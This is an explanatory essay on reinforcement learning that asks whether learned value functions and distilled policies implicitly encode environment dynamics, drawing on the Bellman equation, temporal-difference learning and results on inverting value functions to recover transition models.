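# Do value functions and distilled policies implicitly encode environment dynamics?

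## Values, policies, transition models and what it means to encode one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most agents learn a value function, a policy or both. A value function estimates how much reward lies ahead, and a policy maps each situation to an action. Some agents also learn a transition model, which predicts the situation that will follow each action, but many successful agents do not. Do their value functions and policies still contain knowledge of what follows each action, even though neither was trained to predict it?

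Suppose an agent is at a junction, and its value function gives 5.4 for turning left and 3.1 for turning right, so it turns left. Does it know where turning left leads? One could argue that it does, because the 5.4 must reflect whatever lies down that road, or that it doesn't, because a number doesn't identify a place. This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "know", and we need definitions to separate the two.

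### States, values and the Bellman equation

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment gives a reward and moves to a next state s′. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of each possible next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on nothing else, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe a robot that collects empty cans and whose only state is its battery level, high or low. If it searches when the battery is high, the battery stays high with some probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. Those two numbers are one row of P. A transition model is anything that provides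 such rows, exactly or approximately.

The expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s is r(s,a). A discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 rather than infinity.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q(s,a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a in s and then follows π. Both depend on the policy as well as the environment, so a mountain road may have a much higher value for a careful driver than for a reckless one.

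The rewards from now on consist of the next reward plus γ times everything after it. Taking averages on both sides of that truism yields the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next. Read aloud: the value of an action is the reward it brings straight away, plus the discounted average of what the possible next states are worth, each weighted by its probability. The dynamics appear as the weights of an average.

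In the junction example with γ = 0.9, a left turn has the value 5.4 if it gives no reward and leads for certain to a place with value 6. It has the same value if it gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a place with value 2 or a place with value 10, or if it gives an immediate reward of 0.9 and leads to a place with value 5.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state, and its value functions are written V\* and Q\*. To act on V\*, an agent must look one step ahead and work out which states might follow each action and what they are worth, which requires P. To act on Q\*, it only has to pick the action with the highest value. Sutton and Barto describe Q\* as a cache of all the one-step searches, which lets an agent choose optimal actions while knowing nothing about the states that follow. Action values are attractive because they make knowledge of the dynamics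 unnecessary at the moment of choice, but this also makes it harder to infer from good behaviour that an agent has that knowledge.

### Learning with a model, without one, and from a search

A model-based agent learns approximations of r and P and uses them to compute values or plans. A model-free agent does not learn these approximations. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) describes it as working with action values and estimating the average in the Bellman equation by sampling. The agent acts, observes the next state and reward, and adjusts its estimate. P determines which samples it gets, but the agent keeps no table of P. The label "model-free" therefore describes how an agent learns and which parts it has, but does not specify what information its learned values contain.

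Search uses a model when choosing an action. A chess program doesn't have to learn its model, because the rules of chess determine what each move does to the board. It follows moves and replies several steps deep, scores the final positions with a value function, and carries those scores back to the current move. This is equivalent to expanding the right-hand side of the Bellman equation several times, and it is slow.

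Distillation avoids running a slow search for each decision, but it takes extra training time. Engineers run the search on many positions and train a network to reproduce its choices or evaluations. A single pass through the network then replaces the search. The distilled policy has no model to consult, although it learned from a search that used one.

### Three meanings of "encode"

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous. People apply it to dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing one. Zhu distinguishes a policy, which predicts an action from the situation, from a forward dynamics model, which predicts the outcome from the situation and the action. Both are conditional distributions that can be derived from a single joint distribution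 over actions and observations. But knowing one conditional does not generally determine the other, so this relationship does not settle whether a policy contains a dynamics model.

"Encode" is just as loose and covers at least three claims. The dynamics may be *recoverable*, meaning that an outside observer can compute P from the value function or policy and stated side information, such as the reward. They may be *represented*, meaning that the network's weights or activations contain them in a form that affects its output. Or they may be *usable by the agent*, meaning that the agent itself can draw on them when its goal or environment changes.

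A card of driving times shows how these come apart. A driver keeps it on the dashboard, and it gives the minutes to the station for each road out of each junction, assuming the quickest route afterwards:

| Junction | Road | Minutes to the station |
|---|---|---|
| Church | left | 17 |
| Church | right | 19 |
| Mill | only road | 12 |
| Bridge | only road | 15 |

This is an undiscounted action-value function that uses minutes instead of rewards, so smaller numbers are better. (In Sutton and Barto's example of a commuter driving home, the value of each point on the route is likewise the expected time remaining.) The card doesn't show which junction each road leads to, but an observer who has timed the left road from Church at 5 minutes and the right road at 4 can work it out, provided each road is known to end at a junction on the card. For the left road, 17 minus 5 is 12, and only Mill is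 12 minutes from the station. For the right road, 19 minus 4 is 15, so it leads to Bridge. If Mill and Bridge were both 12 minutes from the station, the subtraction would leave two candidates for each road.

The road network can be recovered from the card, but the card doesn't represent it. Suppose roadworks begin beyond Mill, and the driver crosses out the 12 and writes 30. The entry for the left road at Church is still 17, because the two entries aren't linked. A driver who trusts the card will turn left at Church and sit in the queue.

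Suppose the card is replaced by a sealed device that stores a road map and, when the driver presses its one button, computes the minutes to the station. It displays the same four numbers, but now if a technician changes the Mill road in its memory to 30 minutes, the figure for turning left at Church rises to 35. The device therefore represents the map and uses it to compute the times. The driver still cannot use the map for a new goal, such as reaching the hospital, because the button only gives times to the station. The three meanings also aren't successive levels, each including the one before. In the town where Mill and Bridge are equally far from the station, nobody could recover the stored map from the displayed times without opening the device.

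Psychologists can test for usability from behaviour alone. They change what an outcome is worth and watch what the animal does before it has had any chance to practise. Sutton and Barto describe an experiment, published by Adams and Dickinson in 1981, in which rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected one group with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets altogether. When the lever was returned, disconnected from the dispenser, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, even though pressing it had never made them sick. The accepted explanation is that they combined the knowledge that the lever brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad, though other explanations are possible.

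A year later Adams varied the amount of training. Devaluing the pellets sharply reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but had little effect in rats that had made 500; if anything, they pressed more. Model-free learning would predict the behaviour of the 500-press group, since a stored action value changes only when the agent takes the action again and experiences the new consequence. Both groups had mastered the lever, so an observer cannot tell from skill at the trained task whether an agent has transition knowledge to use.

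### Summaries of consequences, and environments that share them

The argument that value functions encode dynamics starts from the fact that every correct action value must summarize the action's consequences. If a landslide diverts the left turn into a ditch, its correct value falls, and a value function that still gives 5.4 is wrong. In *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, Adamczyk (2025) rearranges the Bellman equation and concludes that a converged value function encodes a model of the dynamics, subject to conditions under which the next state is identifiable. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) make a larger claim for agents trained on many goals: with a sufficiently rich set of reward functions, accurate action values determine a unique and accurate transition model. Their extraction method takes the agent's Q-values, policies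 and rewards and fits a transition model P that satisfies the Bellman equation. This method plays the role of the observer with the stopwatch in the dashboard card example. It shows that the dynamics can be recovered, but not whether the agent could use them.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that different environments can have the same values, which Letcher and colleagues acknowledge before trying to overcome it. In a maze with a single rewarded goal, the best achievable value of a cell depends only on its distance from the goal. The action values therefore indicate whether a step brings the agent closer, but not which of several cells at the same distance it enters. Grimm and colleagues introduced the term "value equivalent" for transition models that yield the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions.

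Sutton and Barto's textbook uses a five-by-five grid on which the agent moves one cell at a time and receives a reward of −1 for bumping into the edge. Any action in cell A gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a fixed cell, and any action in cell B gives 5 and sends it to another. With 25 cells and 4 actions, Q consists of 100 numbers, while an unrestricted P has 2,400 free probabilities (24 for each cell and action), so equations from a single Q cannot determine all of them.

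An observer who also knows all the rewards, the discount factor of 0.9, and that every action has one certain outcome can still only narrow each landing place to five cells. The optimal value of A is 24.4 and its reward is 10, so its landing cell must be worth (24.4 − 10) / 0.9 = 16.0. The optimal value of B is 19.4 and its reward is 5, so its landing cell must also be worth 16.0. Five cells on the board have that value. Moving either landing place to any of those five cells leaves every optimal value unchanged, so 25 different environments share one Q\*. An agent that plays any of them perfectly could use the same action values in the other 24 and still play perfectly.

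If the policy on the same board instead picks its direction at random, cell A is worth 8.8. The sum then gives about −1.3 for the landing cell, and only one cell on the printed board has that value. Random moves often run into the edges, so a cell's value under this policy depends on where it lies on the board. The optimal values in the five tied cells depend only on their distance from A, which is the same for all five. On this board, at least, the better policy's values reveal less about where the actions lead.

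## How learning puts transition information into values

The best reason to think that values contain information about dynamics is the way agents learn them. A model-free agent observes many thousands of transitions between states and updates a value estimate after each one. If those transitions had led to different states, many of the estimates would be different. Transition information therefore certainly affects the values during learning, but it is unclear how much of it they retain.

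### A temporal-difference update, step by step

Most value-learning agents use some form of temporal-difference learning, or TD, for which Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, provided the first formal theory. Suppose an agent in state s receives a reward r and arrives in s′. It then revises its estimate for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

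The agent looks up its current estimate for s′, discounts it by γ and adds r. The result is a new estimate for s that combines one observed step with the existing estimate of what follows. The bracketed term is the new estimate for s minus the old one (the TD error), and the agent adds a fraction α of this difference to the old estimate.

The driver with the dashboard card could have filled it in this way. Suppose the entry for turning left at Church is 21 minutes. The driver turns left, reaches Mill after 5 minutes, and reads 12 on the card for Mill. The total is 17, which is 4 less than 21. If α is one half, the driver changes the entry to 19, and to 18 after another such trip. The driver uses the fact that the road leads to Mill only to choose which entry to read, and writes only a number of minutes on the card.

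Transition probabilities enter the values in the same indirect way. Suppose a diversion sends the left road to Bridge one day in three. Bridge is 15 minutes from the station, so on those days the entry moves towards 20, and on the other days it moves towards 17. With a small α, it eventually hovers around 18, the average of the two weighted by how often each happens. The driver has kept no count of the diversions. Each outcome's probability, which is its weight in the Bellman equation, affects the entry only through how often that outcome causes an update.

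The main alternative is a Monte Carlo method, which waits for the outcome and averages the total rewards that followed each visit to a state. The driver would time the trip from Church to the station and ignore the junctions in between.

### Eight episodes and two answers

Sutton and Barto give a small example in which the two methods disagree. An agent observes eight episodes, with no actions to choose and no discounting, and must estimate the values of states A and B. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and then ends with another reward of 0. Six start in B and end with a reward of 1. One starts in B and ends with a reward of 0.

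The agent received a reward of 1 on six of its eight visits to B, so V(B) = 3/4. The Monte Carlo estimate of V(A) is 0, because the agent visited A once and received no reward afterwards.

TD gives a different answer if the agent trains on the eight episodes as a batch. The agent goes through them repeatedly, applying the summed updates at the end of each pass, until the values stop changing. A's value stops changing when the error on its only observed step, 0 + V(B) − V(A), is zero, so V(A) = V(B) = 3/4.

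The Monte Carlo answer fits the data for A perfectly, but 3/4 is a better prediction for future visits because all we know about A is that it leads to B, and B usually yields a reward. Seven episodes that never visited A have changed its value, and they could only have done so through the observed step from A to B.

Sutton's 1988 paper describes a player who reaches a new position, moves from there to a position that has led to a loss in 90% of past games, and then happens to win. A method that learns from final outcomes treats the new position as a winning one, while TD treats it as bad. TD's estimate relies on the Markov assumption. Sutton notes that TD can do worse than learning from outcomes if players always win from the bad position when they reach it from the new one.

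### The model that batch TD never builds

One could also reach 3/4 by building a model from the observed steps. A went to B every time, and B ended with a reward of 1 in six of eight cases. Using these fractions as the true probabilities gives the maximum-likelihood model, which is the model that makes the observed data most probable. Values calculated as if this model were known to be correct are called the certainty-equivalence estimate.

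Sutton proved that batch TD produces these values in general. Let P̂(i,j) be the fraction of visits to state i after which the process moved to state j, and let r̂(i) be the average reward on leaving i. For episodes that end, without discounting, the values of the fitted model satisfy

V = r̂ + P̂V, and therefore V = (I − P̂)⁻¹ r̂

where I is the identity matrix. One-step TD converges to exactly this V from any starting point, provided that α is small enough and the agent updates after each full pass through the data. Its predictions must also be linear in features that are linearly independent across states, which a table with one entry per state satisfies. The theorem is about predicting outcomes under a fixed way of behaving. It doesn't cover an agent that improves its policy as it learns, or one that computes values with a neural network.

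The agent never forms P̂. With 1,000 states, P̂ would have a million entries, while the table of values has only a thousand. Solving for the values through P̂ may also take a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states. Sutton treats these savings in memory and computation as a large part of TD's appeal.

Sutton's experiment shows that the implicit model improves predictions. A walk starts in the middle of five states in a row and steps left or right with equal probability until it leaves at one end. The learner predicts the probability of leaving on the right. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and trained every method until its estimates stopped changing. The standard supervised rule, which minimizes error on the training outcomes, gave the worst estimates of the true probabilities, and one-step TD gave the best.

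But P̂ mixes the environment's dynamics with the agent's behaviour, because it gives the chance of moving from one state to another under whatever behaviour produced the data. Values learned from it therefore also reflect chance variation in how often the agent took each action. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between going left, to a state worth 10, and going right, to a state worth 0, with no reward on the way and no discounting. If the coin comes up left in seven visits out of ten, batch TD values the junction at 7, although the correct value is 5. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) presents a correction that estimates how often each action appears in the batch and reweights the updates to match the policy. The correction gave lower mean squared error than ordinary TD on three batch tasks.

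### What the sum leaves out

These results support a strong version of the argument that values compress consequences. Batch TD converges to the values a planner would calculate from the maximum-likelihood model of the same data. For predicting expected reward under this policy, the fitted model would add nothing to those values. One might conclude that the value function is a compressed form of the model.

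The trouble is that "compressed" suggests something one can unpack. Suppose A had led to a different state, C, which pays exactly 3/4 every time and then ends. V(A) would still be 3/4. As with the left turn worth 5.4, the average worth of the next states reaches the value, but their identities and separate probabilities disappear into the sum. (How far an observer with side information can reverse the calculation is the subject of the next section.)

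A different algorithm for the same problem makes the loss easy to see. Least-squares TD, which Bradtke and Barto and then Boyan developed in the 1990s, adds up the data into a set of linear equations and solves them directly. For the eight episodes, the equations are:

1·V(A) − 1·V(B) = 0

8·V(B) = 6

The coefficients are counts. The −1 in front of V(B) records the single observed move from A to B. If A had led to C instead, the −1 would be in C's column. After solving the equations, the program can delete them and keep only the two values, both equal to 3/4. Ordinary TD reaches the same values without forming the equations. Both algorithms use the transition, but only least-squares TD records it, and that record is never part of the value function.

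### Stored experience as a crude model

Many agents keep their transitions in a separate store. In experience replay, the agent saves the state, action, reward and next state from each step and uses these records for further updates. DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari video games, works this way.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that such a store has much in common with a learned model. For a state and action that the agent has already tried, it supplies a next state that occurred. Its counts define transition probabilities, as P̂ does. The agent can also plan with it, in their sense of using more computation, but no new data, to improve its predictions or behaviour. Unlike a learned model, it cannot supply a next state for states the agent hasn't visited, and once it is full, new records replace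 old ones.

The correspondence is exact when predictions are linear. Van Hasselt and colleagues cite proofs that fitting a linear model and solving it gives the least-squares TD solution, and that exhaustive replay reaches the same solution as a single least-squares pass. They caution that these equivalences don't extend straightforwardly to non-linear functions, or to agents that choose actions as well as predict.

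Their experiments suggest that the resemblance still matters in practice. On 26 Atari games, they compared Rainbow DQN, which uses replay, with SimPLe, which trains its policy entirely on transitions from a learned model. Each agent had about 100,000 interactions per game. Rainbow scored higher on 17 games, and its median score was roughly 25% higher. Rainbow used 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million generated ones.

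A learned model did have an advantage over replay when the agent used it to look ahead. In a four-room maze, searching several moves forward from the agent's current position improved its behaviour. Replay can't easily do this, because in a rich environment the exact current state is rarely in the replay buffer, and a stored trajectory contains only the one continuation that happened.

When an agent learns with replay, a claim about what its values encode should specify whether it concerns the whole training system or only the Q-network. During training, the system stores an explicit record of where actions led, but the finished network can choose actions without that record. If an engineer copies only the network onto a robot, any transition information the robot still has must be in the network's weights.

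### Why TD may shape a network's features

A network could hold more information than the values it outputs. In a deep agent, the earlier layers turn a state into a list of numbers, its features φ(s), and the last layer combines them using weights w to give the value V(s) = φ(s)·w. Two states with the same value can have different features. If learning organizes the features around the environment's transitions, the network may represent dynamics that don't appear in its output.

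The theory uses the transition matrix P^π, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy π. If each state has a number, multiplying by P^π replaces that number with the average of the numbers at the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. An eigenvector is a set of numbers, one per state, that this averaging only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue.

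For example, if an agent wanders at random through two rooms joined by a narrow door, averaging over next states barely changes a pattern with values near +1 in one room and near −1 in the other, because the agent is usually still in the same room one step later. A pattern that varies haphazardly from cell to cell mostly averages out. The eigenvectors with the largest λ therefore describe the coarse layout of the environment, such as which regions the agent rarely moves between.

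Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, show how TD picks out these patterns. They write the error in the current values as a mixture of eigenvectors. Under an idealized version of TD with smooth, noiseless updates, the part of the error with eigenvalue λ shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.9, the rate is 0.1 for λ = 1 and 0.55 for λ = 0.5. After ten units of time, 37% of the λ = 1 part remains, but only 0.4% of the λ = 0.5 part. The remaining error is therefore increasingly made up of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This happens even in an environment with no rewards, where every correct value is zero. Under Monte Carlo learning, all parts shrink at the same rate, so their proportions in the error stay the same.

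This is weaker evidence for encoding than it may seem. The eigenvector with the largest λ assigns the same number to every state, and it is the same in every environment, since averaging a constant changes nothing. So the error of a single value function becomes nearly uniform across states, and that pattern carries no information about where actions lead. Lyle and Rowland prove that the errors of K value functions, learned from different starting points, come to span the first K eigenvectors, and the eigenvectors after the first do depend on the environment. But all of these errors vanish as learning finishes, so they affect the values only during learning. The correct values at the end are the same whichever method produced them.

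Features might preserve the trace, but Lyle and Rowland find no guarantee of this for an agent with one prediction task. Each update to the features is proportional to the weights w. If rewards are rare, the agent can predict almost correctly by setting w close to zero, and the features then stop changing. They do show that the features come to span the main eigenvectors of P^π in the limit of infinitely many value predictions sharing the same features. This result holds each prediction's random weights fixed, sets the reward to zero, and assumes that P^π has real eigenvalues of different sizes. In a small four-room maze, training the weights as well produced behaviour that differed from the theory.

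In *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) assume that the weights adjust perfectly at every moment instead of staying fixed. As an extra task for each state, their agent predicts how much discounted time it will spend there. They show that when the agent has d features, any set of d eigenvectors other than the main ones is an unstable resting point for learning. This does not prove that TD always finds the main ones, but it did so in simulations with 30 random environments of 50 states each.

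The theorem assumes that the transition matrix has a full set of real eigenvectors, that training covers all states equally, and that the agent can adjust each state's features separately. A neural network breaks the last condition, because changing its weights for one state changes its features for others. Even a simple environment can break the eigenvector condition. When three states follow one another in a fixed cycle and the agent has two features, the features keep rotating indefinitely. Le Lan and colleagues prove that every stage of the rotation is equally good for learning values, so good value prediction doesn't require one fixed encoding of the transitions.

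The result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Predicting future visits to every state requires detailed information about where the policy leads, so the training targets already contain that information. Features trained on the same tasks by Monte Carlo also reflect the dynamics, though in general they capture different patterns. The result mainly concerns which transition information is kept when there are fewer features than states, and it gives little reason to expect the same from an agent that learns one value function for one reward.

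### Adding a loss for dynamics

If value learning reliably produced good dynamics-based features, adding a separate objective for them should make little difference. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, although they designed their agent, MR.Q, for another purpose. MR.Q learns features by predicting the reward, whether the episode ends, and the features of the next state. It then trains a value function and a policy on those features. They call MR.Q model-free because it does no planning when it acts, though its training uses an explicit predictor of next-state features.

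MR.Q builds on a close relative of the batch TD result. Given fixed features and linear predictions, TD has the same solution as a method that learns linear models of reward and dynamics. The error in the resulting values has an upper bound that depends on the errors in predicted reward and predicted next features, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Accurate rewards and dynamics therefore guarantee accurate values, but values can be accurate even when the dynamics are not, as in the earlier example of the states worth 3/4. The practical version of MR.Q uses a non-linear value function and a different prediction target, so the equivalence motivates the design but doesn't strictly describe the finished agent.

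MR.Q performed competitively across 118 environments with a single set of hyperparameters. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the predictive objectives and trained the features through the value function alone, average scores fell on all four groups of tasks. On simulated robot control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, the average fell by about 190 points when the agent received body measurements and about 70 when it received images. On Atari, it fell by 0.78 on a scale where 1 is the gap between random and human play.

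Within the same training budget, learning values alone produced less useful features than predicting what happens next. This counts against the idea that ordinary value learning gives an agent all the dynamics-based features it could use, but it isn't decisive, because the comparison measured scores and not the content of the features. Some of the benefit of prediction may also come from a steadier and more detailed training signal, because value targets shift throughout training as the agent's estimates change.

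## What one value function reveals about the dynamics

Suppose training is over and every value is exactly right. An observer who never saw the agent learn receives the full table of Q(s,a) and V(s) and tries to infer the transition probabilities P. The Bellman equation is usually used to compute Q from the reward r and P. Here only r and P are unknown, so the equation constrains them instead. How tightly it constrains P depends mostly on what the observer already knows.

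One example will serve for most of the argument. In state s, an action a has the value 5.4, and γ is 0.9. Three states can follow: x, worth 10; y, worth 6; and z, worth 2. If their probabilities are p_x, p_y and p_z, which add up to 1, the Bellman equation is

5.4 = r(s,a) + 0.9 (10p_x + 6p_y + 2p_z)

### When the reward is unknown

An observer who doesn't know the reward learns nothing about P from this equation. Whatever the three probabilities are, the equation balances if

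r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

If the action always leads to x, the reward must be 5.4 − 9 = −3.6. If it always leads to y, the reward is 0, and if it always leads to z, the reward is +3.6. The same action value can therefore come from a low reward followed by a good state or a high reward followed by a bad state.

The observer can make the same adjustment for every state-action pair at once, because each pair has its own reward. The altered environment still has the original action values. For a fixed policy and a given r and P, the Bellman equations have only one solution, so if the old Q satisfies all of them under the new r and P, it must be the new environment's action-value function.

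Action values constrain the dynamics more if the reward depends only on the state in which the agent arrives. Suppose s has a second action, b, worth 3.1. If each action can have its own reward, both could lead to x, with rewards of −3.6 and −5.9. But if the reward depends only on arriving in x, two actions that always lead there must have the same value. Since these two have different values, at least one must sometimes lead elsewhere. The observer learns this about P without seeing any rewards, but doesn't learn where either action leads.

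Even if the reward depends only on the state the agent is leaving, a value function doesn't determine the dynamics. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example with γ = 0.5, in which a state with value 1.5 could give a reward of 1 and lead to a state with value 1, or give a reward of 0.8 and lead to a state with value 1.4. Turner also proves that, with rewards of this kind, the whole reward function can be recovered from the optimal values and the transitions. The optimal values and the reward generally aren't enough to recover the transitions, because there are many more unknowns to find.

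### One equation for many probabilities

Now suppose the observer knows that the reward for a is 0. The next state must then be worth 5.4 / 0.9 = 6 on average, so

10p_x + 6p_y + 2p_z = 6

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to p_x = p_z. If both equal t, then p_y = 1 − 2t, and t can be anything from 0 to ½. At t = 0 the action always leads to y, and at t = ½ it leads to x or z with equal probability and never to y. The equation therefore rules out dynamics in which x and z aren't equally likely, but the probability of y could still be anything from 0 to 1.

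In general, each state and action has |S| unknown transition probabilities, where |S| is the number of states. These must sum to 1 and satisfy the Bellman equation, which leaves |S| − 2 degrees of freedom. If all the possible next states have the same value, the Bellman equation adds no constraint and |S| − 1 remain. With a thousand states, the equations for one Q would remove only about one in a thousand of the degrees of freedom in P.

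The constraint can be much tighter in special cases. If Q(s,a) were 9.0, the next state would have to be worth 10 on average. No state is worth more than 10, so the action must always lead to x. The observer can also find the probabilities if only two next states are possible and their values differ. If y is impossible in the example, x and z must each have a probability of ½. Similarly, an observer of the can-collecting robot who knows the reward for searching and the values of both battery levels can solve for α, the chance that the battery stays high. Letcher and colleagues prove more generally that if the observer knows which two states can follow each action, one reward function is enough to find the probabilities for almost all choices of reward.

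### Inverting the equation when outcomes are certain

If the observer also knows that every action has one certain outcome, only t = 0 remains, and the next state must be y. Adamczyk writes this step as a formula:

s′ = V⁻¹( (Q(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ )

The fraction gives the next state's value, here 6, and V⁻¹ finds the state with that value, as in the lookup from the dashboard card. The formula works for any policy, provided that Q and V both belong to that policy. It requires a deterministic environment, a known reward and discount factor, and a different value for every state. Adamczyk argues that knowing the reward and discount factor is a modest requirement, since engineers often choose both by hand.

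The observer may not notice if one of these assumptions is false. Suppose the action leads to x or z with equal probability. An observer who assumes the action always leads to the same state still calculates 6 and concludes that it leads to y, which it never reaches, yet the Bellman equation balances. The same thing happens if the action pays 3.6 and leads to z but the observer believes that it pays nothing. The observer could detect the error if the action led to x or y with equal probability, because the average would be 8, which matches no state in the example. In an environment with thousands of states, though, some state will often have a value close to the average by chance.

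### How much error the inversion can tolerate

The values of a trained agent are only approximately right. Adamczyk considers a table in which every Q-value is within ε of the truth and any two states differ in true value by more than δ. Picking the state whose value is closest to the calculated one gives the right answer as long as

ε < δ / (2/γ + 2)

The table's value for each candidate state may be wrong by ε, and the calculated value may be wrong by ε/γ because the observer divides Q by γ. In the example the smallest gap is 4, so the lookup works for ε up to about 0.95.

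The worst case shows why it fails beyond that. With errors of 0.9, the table could give 6.3 for the action, 5.1 for y and 9.1 for x. The calculated value would then be 7.0, which is still closer to the value for y (1.9 away) than to the value for x (2.1 away). With errors of 1, the calculated value could be 7.1 while the table gives 5 for y and 9 for x, so the observer would wrongly choose x.

For a single reward function, Letcher and colleagues prove the same limit for this lookup. They also show that no other method can guarantee a correct answer once errors reach a certain size, which is 1.8 in the example. The action would be worth 5.4 if it led to y and 9.0 if it led to x. An estimate of 7.2 is 1.8 away from each, so it fits both equally well.

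Adamczyk checked the formula on an empty five-by-five grid with four moves and γ = 0.99. Each cell had a random reward between −1 and 1. With precisely calculated values, the lookup found the correct next state for every cell and move. Adamczyk then stopped the calculation early to introduce errors, using sets of 20 reward functions with similar smallest gaps. The lookup still worked with larger errors when the gaps were larger, as the theorem predicts. This confirms the algebra, but the test used no neural network, and random rewards in every cell make ties between values extremely unlikely.

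Adamczyk also concludes that a larger discount factor γ makes the inversion more tolerant of error. That is true if the gaps stay the same, but changing γ changes the gaps too. In a corridor with a single reward of 1 at its end, a cell d steps away is worth γ^d. The cells 10 and 11 steps away differ in value by 0.035 when γ is 0.9, but by only 0.009 when γ is 0.99, so the tolerance there falls from about 0.008 to 0.002.

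For continuous states, such as positions along a track, Adamczyk assumes that the values of any two states differ by more than L times the distance between them. The error in the inferred next state is then less than ε(1 + γ)/(γL), so a steeper value function gives a more precise estimate. Letcher and colleagues object that this condition rarely holds in practice. On a track, a continuous value function can meet it only by always rising or always falling, which rules out a goal in the middle with equal values on either side. On a plane, no continuous value function can meet it, because many different states must share the same value.

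### "Almost all" rewards and the rewards people use

When an environment has finitely many states and deterministic transitions, its states almost always all have different values. Letcher and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, for any policy and almost all reward functions in such an environment, the action values for a single reward function determine the transition function P uniquely.

In their setting the reward depends on the state the agent enters, so the observer compares r(s′) + γV(s′) across possible next states. If the transitions and policy are fixed, these totals are an invertible linear function of the rewards. Two given states have the same total only if the rewards satisfy a particular linear equation, and invertibility ensures that some rewards violate it. An environment with 25 states has 300 pairs of states, and so 300 equations. If someone draws the 25 rewards at random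 from a continuous range, the probability that any two states have the same total is zero. The argument extends to optimal policies because a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies.

People design rewards rather than drawing them at random, and they often give 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else. With 25 states, only 25 reward functions have this form, so a theorem about almost all reward functions could fail for every one of them. Letcher and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't carry over to such rewards.

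An open five-by-five grid with a goal in the top right corner shows how badly it can fail. Cells at the same distance d from the goal all have the value γ^d, so the 25 cells have only nine different values, and only the goal and the opposite corner have unique ones. Adamczyk suggests considering only the tied states near the current one. That helps here, but from most cells, moving up and moving right both bring the agent one step closer to the goal, so the two actions have the same value. An observer who knows that every move goes to an adjacent cell still can't tell which of the two goes up.

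Values under random movement don't distinguish every cell on this grid either. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal through the goal, so each cell off that diagonal has the same value as its mirror image. Chess is a more extreme case. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, with no discounting, every position has one of only three values under perfect play.

A trained network will rarely output exactly the same number for two states whose true values are equal, so a lookup will usually return a single answer. But any difference between those outputs comes from approximation error and carries no information about where the action leads.

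Letcher and colleagues offer two ways to avoid ties. Adding a small random number to each state's reward makes P identifiable with probability 1. Making the reward fall with distance from the goal along a bell curve works for almost every goal position. Both methods change the training reward to let an observer recover the dynamics later, so they don't help with an agent already trained on a sparse reward.

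Even when no two values are exactly equal, the gaps between them may be too small to be useful. If 25 values were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the smallest gap would be about 0.0016 on average, and with γ = 0.9 the lookup would tolerate errors of only about 0.0004. With 10,000 states, the average smallest gap would be about 0.00000001, which is finer than the standard 32-bit number format can represent near 1. The theorem removes the ambiguity for exact values, but in large environments it may be impossible to estimate values accurately enough for the lookup to work.

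### Turner's theorem and the values of states

Letcher and colleagues summarize Turner's Theorem F.117 as a proof that V\* recovers deterministic environments up to isomorphism. Turner's proof uses one optimal value function for each state, and the observer must know which reward produced each of them. The summary is easy to misread as a claim about a single value function.

If one state has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0, the other states with the highest positive value are one step away from it. Repeating this with the reward on each state in turn shows which states lead directly to which. A single one of these value functions shows only how far each state is from one goal, as in the grid.

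"Up to isomorphism" means that the observer recovers which states lead to which, but not the names of the actions. V\* has one entry per state, so the observer can use it to learn that some action leads from s to y, but not which one. Q has an entry for each state-action pair, so the observer can also identify the action.

The method fails when outcomes are uncertain, as an example from Turner shows. From one state, the agent can go with certainty to a second state or a third, or take a gamble that leads to the second with probability p and otherwise to the third. The gamble is never better than going straight to the better of the two, so no optimal state value depends on p, whatever the rewards are. An observer who has the action values can still calculate p from the gamble's Q-value, provided the second and third states have different values and the reward for the gamble is known.

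### Models that differ but give the same values

Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent learning a model can benefit from the same ambiguity that hinders an observer. If many transition models lead to the same values, the agent can choose whichever is easiest to learn.

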